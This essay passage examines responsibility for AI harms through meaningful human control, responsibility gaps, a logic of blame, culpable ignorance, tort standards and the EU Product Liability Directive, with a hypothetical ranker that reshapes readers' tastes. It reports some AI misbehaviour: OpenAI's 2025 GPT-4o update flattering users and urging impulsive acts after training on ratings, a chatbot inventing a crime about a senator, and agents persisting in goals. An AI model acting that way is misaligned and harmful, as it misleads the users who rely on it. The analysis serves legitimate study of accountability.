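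If people can control a machine without predicting each of its decisions, we need to know what their control consists in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, answer with a theory that they developed for weapons but apply more widely. They adapt it from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility, which says that responsible people have *guidance control* over what they do. (This is a more demanding idea than the guidance that Frankfurt attributed to spiders.)

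Guidance control has two parts. The first is *reasons-responsiveness*, which means that the process leading to the action must be able to recognise strong reasons for acting differently, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may recognise that he ought to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to act on that reason. The second part is ownership, which means that the agent accepts that the process is her own and that others may hold her to account for its results. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin, for example, is still accountable for the result.

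Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that the process by which people act can include machines. They therefore turn the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over a machine.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would be different if the reasons or facts were. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The ranker responds to clicks in much the same way. This looks like responding to readers' interests as long as readers click on articles they are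 glad to have read, but the ranker's behaviour would not change if the editors decided that it was wrong to encourage a taste for sensational news.

The system that has to meet the condition can include people. Suppose an editor reads a weekly survey of readers' tastes and can push some kinds of article down the feed. The ranker and the editor together may then track the editor's reasons, although the ranker still has no information about tastes. The reasons don't have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. By the same standard, a company that wants its readers hooked has meaningful control over a ranker that hooks them.

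The *tracing* condition concerns knowledge more directly. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may hold her to account for those effects. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for understanding with a thermometer. Its mercury tracks the temperature, but someone who does not know that mercury expands and contracts would not meet the tracing condition.

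Tracing can fail even when somebody understands the system well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that it is but overestimate what the weapon can do. No individual meets both parts of the condition, and the two philosophers think there is arguably a responsibility gap. A news company could easily end up like this. Its engineers have read the survey but think ethics is the managers' job, while the managers accept that they answer for the product but believe it only gives people what they already want.

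The tracing condition supports a strict version of the developer view, in which the knowledge must belong to a person who also knows that she is answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend it on the grounds that tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as assign blame. An engineer who feels no responsibility is unlikely to act on what she knows, and a manager who misunderstands the product lacks the knowledge needed to prevent harm.

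### Gaps in responsibility or gaps in control?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the whole search for ways to close responsibility gaps is a mistake, because there are none. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself. (One exception would be to blame the artificial agent, but machines today do not seem to be moral agents.)

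This argument is weaker than it seems because it depends on the word "fitting". People who worry about gaps could instead define a gap as a case in which a machine causes serious harm and nobody is to blame, though somebody would have been if a person had done the same thing. Johannes Himmelreich defines gaps in roughly this way, and his definition contains no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that an agent that cannot respond to moral reasons should be compared to a young child rather than an adult. We do not think there is a gap in blame when a toddler breaks a window.

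The parents, however, may be to blame. This is closer to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's more persuasive argument, that blame can be indirect. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame because he chose to drink and drive. The person to blame need not be the one who was directly involved. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the people who directly contribute to an artificial agent's decisions its *operators*, and those who design, build, maintain or regulate it its *enablers*. In their example, safety officers at a factory fail to introduce crucial safety measures, and a machine injures a worker. The people running the machine have an excuse, but the safety officers are indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no operators, but it has enablers, and their negligence may cause an accident.

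Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame, even indirectly. A careful driver may hit someone because the sun was in her eyes. Such accidents can be terrible, but they are within the range of risk we accept when we let people drive.

They think we should worry about a *control gap*, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. By moral control they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A ranker cannot do this, but its makers could build it to behave as if it did. On this view, risk is the measure of the shortfall, so an agent has a control gap if and only if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. If it is unacceptable to change what 30% of readers want without telling them, the ranker has a control gap as soon as the company releases it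 with policy B, before anyone's tastes have changed.

Enablers have a duty to close such gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do it. Two increase control, by making the artificial agent a genuine moral agent or by helping it imitate one under human supervision. The other two reduce the control it needs, by adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates. For example, the editor might supervise the ranker using her weekly survey. A barrier might limit the number of sensational articles in each feed, and a restriction might keep the ranker away from children's accounts. To supervise the ranker, the editor needs to know what is happening to readers' tastes, but the limit and the restriction reduce the risk even if nobody knows this.

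A developer can therefore act on a control gap in advance, whereas a responsibility gap appears only when people look for someone to blame. Whether the system represents the outcome also matters less for a control gap. Adding a variable for tastes would not close the gap unless the ranker also behaved as the reasons about tastes required, and a ranker without that variable could be safe enough if others had limited what it can do.

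In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. *Control misalignments* concern how control is distributed. Suppose one of six engineers ignored the survey, but the company has deleted the records that would show which one. Someone is to blame, but nobody can tell who, so the gap is epistemic. If the company instead makes an editor answerable for readers' welfare but gives her no way to alter the feed, the problem is presumably a control misalignment, which better records would not solve. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly require that a person's responsibility match her ability and authority to control the system.

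### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that many people are usually responsible for what AI does, contrary to the claim that nobody may be. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify what she did. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. She need not have been at fault or have foreseen the harm.

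Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver takes every reasonable precaution but, through bad luck, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the driver would disrespect the parents by telling them that the accident had nothing to do with him. He thinks the driver owes them an account of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener imagines an automated car whose software, designed by Carol, sometimes misclassifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and so are any testers, regulators and designers who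 contributed to it. The size of a person's contribution may affect the strength of their obligation to answer, but not whether they have one.

Making everyone answer is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that suitable people could *take* responsibility by volunteering to answer, so that others can question them without injustice.

Kiener's account is the main challenge to the claim that responsibility requires knowledge. On his account, the engineers who built the ranker could be answerable for the shift in tastes even if they never learned of it. This does not show that they would be to blame, but Kiener says blame may still be appropriate if their answers reveal a fault. What they knew would presumably be one of the first things to ask about. He also thinks a fair practice of answering might leave little need for blame, which seems optimistic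 when a company knew exactly what it was doing.

To choose among the many candidates, Gong (2025) proposes in *Closing the Responsibility Gap* that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go primarily to people who voluntarily and intentionally exercised *prerequisite control*, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. Prerequisite control is control that led to the situation becoming uncontrolled. For the ranker, these people would be those who decided to train it on clicks and release it in the hope of more revenue. Gong's second condition requires knowledge of the developer's own gains, not of the harm.

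Gong holds that every case of a responsibility gap contains at least one person who exercised prerequisite control and expected to benefit personally. But suppose volunteers build a ranker for a charity and give it away, and it changes readers' tastes in a way that nobody wanted. The volunteers exercised prerequisite control, but it is not obvious that they expected any personal benefit. If the satisfaction of helping counts as a benefit, the second condition will exclude hardly anyone who acts voluntarily.

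### A logic of blame

The debate so far relies on a loose idea of what an agent must know to be blamed. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) make this exact by defining an agent as *blamable* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent knew how to prevent it.

They illustrate it with a truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a crossroads. A driver coming from the side can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by speeding up, but she does not know which, because she does not know the truck's speed. She slows down and they collide, although speeding up would have saved her. She could have prevented the collision but did not know how, so she is not blamable. A self-driving car would be blamable if it received the truck's exact speed by radio and still slowed down.

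The logic in Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, allows the party who knows and the party who could act to be different. It deals with *second-order know-how*, which is one party's knowledge of how another party could bring about or prevent an outcome. Let C be the party who knows, D the party who could act and φ the outcome. Then B(C, D) is true if and only if

1. φ came about, and
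2. there is an action open to D that would prevent φ, whatever anyone else does, in every state that C could not tell apart from the actual one beforehand.

When C and D are the same party, this is ordinary blame.

Naumov and Tao apply the idea of second-order blame to a murder. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychiatrist at his university's clinic that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. In their simplified model, the attack could come in October or November, and her parents could save her by taking her away in the right month. The university knew which month that was, but the parents did not. The parents are therefore not blamable, while the university is blamable in the second-order sense because it knew how they could have prevented her death. Poddar is blamable in the ordinary sense because he knew that he could refrain. The parents sued, and in 1976 the California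 Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in such a case must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

We can construct an example with the same structure using a ranker. Suppose that either crime stories or health scares, but not both, give readers a taste for sensational news. Crime stories do so in state *s*₁, and health scares do so in state *s*₂. If the ranker demotes the kind that creates the taste, the share stays at 30%. Otherwise it rises to 60%. The ranker can demote only one kind, because it could not fill the feed if it demoted both. Click figures are the same in both states, so the ranker cannot distinguish the states. The developer, a separate firm, has surveyed readers and knows that the state is *s*₁, but it has sold the ranker to the news company and can no longer alter it. The ranker demotes health scares, and the share rises to 60%.

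| Who knows (C) | Who could act (D) | Is B(C, D) true? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Ranker | No | Demoting crime stories fails in *s*₂, and demoting health scares fails in *s*₁ |
| Developer | Developer | No | Nothing the developer can do itself changes the feed |
| Developer | Ranker | Yes | The developer can rule out *s*₂, and demoting crime stories works in *s*₁ |
| Ranker | Developer | No | The developer has no action that works |
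| Both together | Both together | Yes | The developer's knowledge rules out *s*₂, and the ranker has the action |

The developer would have an effective action of its own, and would be blamable in the ordinary sense, if it could still send the ranker an update.

The table seems to favour the developer view, but its reason for excusing the ranker is not quite right. If there were enough other articles, the ranker could demote both kinds. That single action would prevent the shift in both *s*₁ and *s*₂, so by the definition the ranker would know how to prevent it and would be blamable. Yet it would still have no state that represented readers' tastes, so even a very simple machine can know how to prevent an outcome in this sense.

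The logic therefore has to assume that the parties can have knowledge and can be blamed. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) note that "responsibility gap" can refer either to agents that lack moral agency or to group decisions for which no single agent is responsible. They study only the second. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would exempt both the ranker and the self-driving car from blame because neither can respond to moral reasons, however well it can tell situations apart.

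### Can knowledge and power add up when different parties hold them?

In the last row of the table, the ranker and the developer are blamable together, although they may never have exchanged any information. This follows from a general rule of the logic. If C knew how D could have prevented the outcome, then any group that includes C knew how any group that includes D could have prevented it, because a group can rule out a state if any of its members can.

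A natural objection is that one party's knowledge and another party's power do not combine to give control. The woman at the safe can turn the dial and her friend abroad knows the combination, but while the friend stays silent, the two of them do not control whether the safe opens. If the friend phones and tells her the combination, the woman can open the safe on purpose, but then she has the knowledge herself.

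The objection is right about pairs like this one, but the party who acts does not always need to have all the knowledge. One party's knowledge and another's power can together give them control when the knowledge determines how the power is used. On a ship, for example, a helmsman can steer without knowing where the rocks are if a navigator who does know gives the order to turn ten degrees to the left. Together they control whether the ship avoids the rocks, because what the navigator knows determines how the helmsman steers.

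The same is true of the ranker. Suppose the developer tells the news company what its survey found, and the company has the ranker demote crime stories and arranges to change the instruction if a later survey gives a different result. What people know about readers' tastes then leads the ranker to do what keeps the share at 30%, although the ranker still does not represent those tastes. The people and the ranker together control the share. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires something similar, but the logic's rule for combining groups has no such requirement.

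The friend who knew the combination and never telephoned may be to blame if something terrible happened because the safe stayed shut. She did not control the safe, but she controlled whether to call. The logic can represent this if we add warning as an action. If the news company would have heeded a warning from the developer, the developer knew of something it could do to prevent the shift, and it is blamable in the ordinary sense. If the company would have ignored the warning in order to keep its clicks, the developer could not have prevented the shift. The developer would still have had second-order know-how, but it seems harsh to blame it for more than failing to try. Second-order know-how therefore explains a duty to warn better than it explains blame for the outcome.

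A warning also needs a recipient that can use it. Tarasoff's parents could have understood a warning, but the only way to warn a ranker that has no variable for tastes is to change its program or instructions. The duty in its case is therefore to warn the people who run it.

The rule for larger groups also has the odd consequence that if the developer and the ranker are blamable together, they remain so when the group includes someone uninvolved, such as a cook in the company canteen. Naumov and Tao recognise this and show how to define narrower kinds of blame, for example by looking for a smallest group that knew how somebody could have prevented the outcome. In the two-state example, that group is the developer alone.

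The developer may be a group whose members know different things. In the earlier example, the engineers had read the survey and the managers had not. Under the logic, they are blamable together if the managers could have taken an action that the engineers knew would prevent the shift. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, there is arguably a gap, because no individual meets the tracing condition. They are right that nobody was in control in the sense that matters, since the engineers' knowledge did not influence the managers' decisions, but an individual may still be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would ask who was supposed to make sure that survey results reached the managers.

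Responsibility gaps can arise in a group even if everyone knows everything. Naumov and Tao's 2025 paper discusses the American procedure for launching nuclear missiles, in which the President must give an order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she could have guaranteed that it would not happen. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch. If the country is under attack and the missiles are not launched, none of the three is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a launch on their own.

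They prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a yes-or-no procedure avoids all such gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In an elected dictatorship, however the process unfolds, one agent could at some point guarantee either answer. Suppose a news company demotes crime stories only if a product manager and a safety officer both approve. If either refuses and tastes shift, neither could have guaranteed the demotion, so neither counts as responsible. The company could close the gap by letting one of them make the final decision.

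Strangely, though, even the person who refused is not responsible under this definition. If the manager approved the demotion and the safety officer blocked it, most people would want to question the safety officer. Naumov and Tao mention another kind of responsibility, for seeing to it that something does or does not happen, which would make the President responsible for withholding the order. The safety officer similarly looks responsible for the shift. So the theorem can help someone design an approval process, but it does not determine who is responsible when the process goes wrong.

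### Knowing only that something will go wrong

The developer in the two-state example is unusually well informed. A more typical developer knows that a system trained on clicks will probably change its users in some unwelcome way, but not what the change will be or which articles will cause it. Suppose one of five kinds of article will shift readers' tastes, each kind is equally likely to be the cause, and the ranker can demote only one. A developer who guesses has a one in five chance of preventing the shift, so the developer does not know how to prevent it by demoting articles. If blame requires that knowledge, developers who find out less are less exposed to blame.

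This excuse fails if the developer could have run a test. Surveying readers and then demoting whatever is shifting their tastes is a single plan that works in all five states, like the doctor's plan to test for an allergy first. Naumov and Tao (2025) discuss a similar case in which an agent knows she will be confused for a while but will later know how to get the outcome she wants. They think she is responsible if she ends up with the other outcome.

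A developer also has the simpler option of not releasing the ranker, which would prevent the shift, and any other effect of the ranker, in every state. Naumov and Tao's definition would therefore make the developer blamable for every effect its product ever had, because the definition does not require anyone to have known that the effect was likely. The same reasoning would wrongly make Williams's lorry driver blamable for the child's death, because he could have stayed at home that day.

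The example shows a problem for anyone who looks for responsibility in earlier decisions, including Gong and, to some extent, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks. The harm was easier to prevent at earlier stages, but people knew less about it then. When the company decided to build a ranker, a single vote could have prevented the shift in tastes, but perhaps nobody voting had thought about readers' tastes. A year later, an engineer may know exactly what is happening but have no power to stop it.

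Blame for an earlier decision must therefore depend on what the people who made it knew about the risk, and knowing of a general risk can be enough for some blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that enablers who create an unacceptable risk are directly to blame for creating it, even if no harm results, and indirectly to blame for any harm that does result. The developer can reduce the risk without knowing which harm will occur. If it first gives policy B to only 1% of users, any unforeseen effect is limited to those users, and a 30-point shift among them changes the tastes of 0.3% of the whole audience instead of 30%.

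But the description of the risk must not be too general, because almost anyone who releases a product knows that it might harm someone. Kiener avoids this problem by requiring an obligation to guard against a particular type of harm, such as a car hitting pedestrians. The answer then depends on how we sort harms into types. The ranker's effect would count as "changing what readers want" but not as "showing readers false information". A developer who had guarded only against false information could say that nobody had told it to look for other harms.

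That may be a fair excuse for the first company to train a ranker on clicks, but a poor one after many others have done so. Why the developer is ignorant also matters. In the two-state example, a developer that never surveyed readers could not tell *s*₁ from *s*₂, so it would not be blamable for failing to warn the news company, even if it had skipped the survey for that reason.

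## When should a developer have known?

Most people would not excuse a developer that skipped its survey to avoid learning what its ranker does to readers. They would call the developer's ignorance *culpable*, meaning that it is the developer's own fault.

Holly Smith gave this idea its standard form in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one example, a doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen to help it breathe, and the oxygen damages the baby's eyes. The doctor does not know of the danger, but he would have if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls the earlier failure the *benighting act* and the later one the *unwitting wrongful act*. We blame the doctor for giving the oxygen because we blame him for not keeping up with the journals. In the developer's case, skipping the survey is the benighting act and releasing policy B is the unwitting wrongful act.

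It is less clear how far a developer's blame for being careless extends to the outcome. Suppose two companies skip the same survey, but only one company's ranker changes its readers' tastes. The companies were equally careless. If the company whose ranker changed tastes is also to blame for that change, it is more to blame than the other partly because of bad luck.

The main objection to this way of tracing blame is that the earlier failure may also have been unwitting. Perhaps the engineers skipped the survey because it never occurred to them that a ranker can change what people want. To blame them for that, we would need to find a still earlier failure, such as not reading the research on recommender systems, but perhaps they didn't know they ought to read it. Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2004) argued that tracing blame back in this way can end only with someone who knowingly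 did wrong. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame, because it is hard to tell whether they ever knowingly did wrong.

William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the search can end sooner. On his view, ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person to avoid it, given her abilities and opportunities, and she didn't because of faults such as laziness or overconfidence. An engineer who dismisses a colleague's question about readers' tastes may sincerely think it silly, but he is still to blame for not finding out. This reply is persuasive when the developer had some hint of trouble. It is a weaker reason to blame the first company to train a ranker on clicks, because that company may have had no such hint.

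### What the law requires someone to know

Courts do not usually ask whether a party chose knowingly. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, and it caught fire and burned them down. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court instead held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person. *Constructive knowledge* is the legal term for facts that the law treats a party as knowing because the party should have known them.

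Legal standards differ in how much actual knowledge they require. Definitions vary by country and between criminal and civil law, but the main standards are roughly as follows.

| Standard | What must the party have known? | A company that meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | That it was aiming at the outcome or, in much of the law, that the outcome was practically certain | It loads policy B because it wants readers to crave sensational news |
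| Recklessness | That there was a serious and unjustified risk, which it took anyway | It reads a warning that policy B may well change readers' tastes, and releases it without checking |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a reasonable party in its position would have known of the risk | It never thinks about tastes, although its competitors have surveyed readers for years |
| Strict liability | Nothing, even if a reasonable party would not have known either | It surveys readers carefully and finds no change, but its product harms them |

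American tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, counts people as intending a result if they are substantially certain that their act will produce it. The tactical bomber would therefore intend the civilians' deaths under tort law, though not under the doctrine of double effect. A company that released policy B only for the clicks would likewise intend the 60% if it had a reliable forecast of it.

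### Agents without intentions

Suppose a chatbot makes up a crime and says a senator committed it. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The chatbot may not have known anything in the sense the law requires, and nobody at the company saw the statement before the public did. The senator may have no claim, although she might have had one if an employee had made up the story.

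Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that much of the law on speech, copyright and crime makes liability depend on intention or a similar state of mind. Current AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do, so companies that use them might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, which apply to conduct regardless of anyone's state of mind. They regard an AI system as an agent that creates risks without intending anything. In their view, the people who design, deploy and use it are responsible and should bear the costs of the risks they impose on others.

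This approach suits the ranker because a court could ask whether the company took reasonable care over its readers without first finding out whether the ranker represents their tastes. The approach might also be useful for systems that do have intentions of some kind, since a court would usually find it easier to examine a developer's precautions than to run behavioural tests of intention like those of Ward and colleagues.

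In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are less willing than Ayres and Balkin to set intention aside. They point to experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They do not think this requires making AI systems legal persons. The disagreement matters most for systems more sophisticated than the ranker. The ranker has no variable for tastes, so a court would find little reason to treat the shift as intentional and would need an objective standard anyway.

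### Why foreseeing harm depends on looking for it

A court that applies the negligence standard has to decide what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that our ordinary sense of what is foreseeable is a poor guide to AI, because it comes from experience with people, who share a biology and much of their upbringing. For example, when Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. A human shopkeeper would not have done that, so the office workers had no reason to expect it.

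Developers can learn what to expect by testing their systems, but Rane thinks they currently have little incentive to do so. One reason may be that a company that discovers a danger can no longer claim it was unforeseeable. Whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on the developer's own diligence. For example, a company that has tried policy B on a few users and surveyed them can easily foresee the shift to 60%, which almost anyone else would find hard to predict.

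To change the incentive, Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a detailed analysis of how its system behaves, or by having independent testers examine the system across its actual uses. A developer that avoided finding out how its system behaves would have no evidence to offer in its defence. Rane compares this to an old rule of negligence law, under which a court can infer carelessness from the accident itself when the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

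The proposal would remove the advantage of deliberate ignorance, but it doesn't specify what developers should test for. A news company could publish hundreds of pages on whether its ranker spreads false information without testing whether the ranker changes readers' tastes. Rane also overstates the case in claiming that the makers of the leading closed systems publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, says that the company describes its safety tests for major releases in public documents called system cards.

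### Control and learning in EU product law

The European Union has revised its rules on defective products so that they clearly cover AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It mainly imposes strict liability. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

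The injured person doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings either. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If her case is plausible, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses.

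The directive defines control broadly. A product remains within the *manufacturer's control* for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. Authorising another company to modify the product or add a component also counts as control. The manufacturer has control even if it doesn't use its power or know that anything needs changing, like the driving instructor with her own brake pedal. Such control over the product need not amount to control over its effects on people in any of the senses that philosophers have proposed.

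A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect if it shows that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. But it cannot use this defense if the defect comes from software within its control, or from its failure to supply an update that was necessary for safety. A developer that sells a ranker and can no longer alter it could therefore still use the defense, but a developer that can send updates could not.

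A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by pointing out that the product learned its dangerous behaviour after release. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they have to consider the effect of its ability to go on learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is consistent with Matthias's claim about blame, because a company can owe compensation without being to blame.

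If learning changes a product substantially, the law treats the result as a new product, and a new ten-year period for bringing claims begins at the time of the change. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and creates a hazard, increases the risk or changes the kind of hazard. The rule fits a single large update better than it fits nightly retraining, which might change a ranker greatly over a year without making a substantial change on any one night.

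### What nobody could have discovered

Knowledge affects liability under the directive through one defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew.

This defence is harder to satisfy than the negligence standard. Suppose a small company's ranker makes some of its readers clinically depressed, and neither the company nor its competitors ever looked for this effect. A court might decide that a reasonable company in its position would not have known. But psychologists have standard questionnaires for depression, and a trial that used one would have revealed the problem. The defence would therefore fail, at least if a defect counts as discoverable whenever existing methods would have revealed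 it.

The preamble applies this test for as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. So a company that can still update a ranker it released five years ago has a reason to keep up with research, because a defect that nobody could have discovered at release may have become discoverable since.

Some governments think the defence protects manufacturers too much, and the directive lets them limit or remove it under certain conditions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

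However, the directive would do little about the ranker's effect on tastes, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for their work. Discrimination and violations of privacy are not enough by themselves to support a claim. A reader who came to prefer sensational news would therefore have no claim, though one who became clinically depressed might.

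Such a reader would have to rely on other laws. In Italy, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption about causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

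The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text read "after" that date, but Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to "after December 8". Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

Member states also have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late in preparing. Reed Smith found that, with less than four months left, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Sweden's law is due to start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline, under a proposal that a parliamentary committee backed in November (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till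 en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by early December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its account of what went wrong, published on 2 May, shows how a developer can have some relevant knowledge before a release, but not enough.

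The update combined several changes to training, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI was not aiming for sycophancy, and its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it.

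Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some of them were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

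The users' response was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people often like flattery. A trial that measures how much people like a model cannot easily distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on the ratings that had helped to cause the problem.

On its own account, OpenAI did not intend the sycophancy in the legal sense. It is less clear whether the company was reckless. It knew that sycophancy was a general risk, and it had a sign that something was wrong with this model. But recklessness requires knowing what risk one is taking, and a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off does not identify the risk. The case for negligence is stronger. OpenAI had discussed the risk, discouraged the behaviour in its guidelines and added a reward for pleasing users, so it could reasonably have tested for sycophancy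 before the release. Precautions were also more important because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, since two days of monitoring ordinary use revealed it.

This verdict is tentative because OpenAI wrote the account of its own conduct, and because the testers' doubts look more significant in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about almost every update, going ahead with this one was less careless.

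OpenAI clearly had control over the model in the directive's sense. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday night, and restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. But before the release, its knowledge was spread among different people. Some researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, some testers sensed that something was wrong, and those who approved the release had figures showing that users were happy. Like the news company whose managers had not read the engineers' survey, OpenAI as a whole had information that it did not use.

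OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative. Its account of what happened to GPT-4o also changes what other developers should know. A company that trained a chatbot on users' ratings in 2024 might have said it had not thought of flattery, though researchers had already warned about the effects of such feedback. Now that OpenAI's account is public, a company doing the same would find it much harder to explain why it had not tested for flattery.
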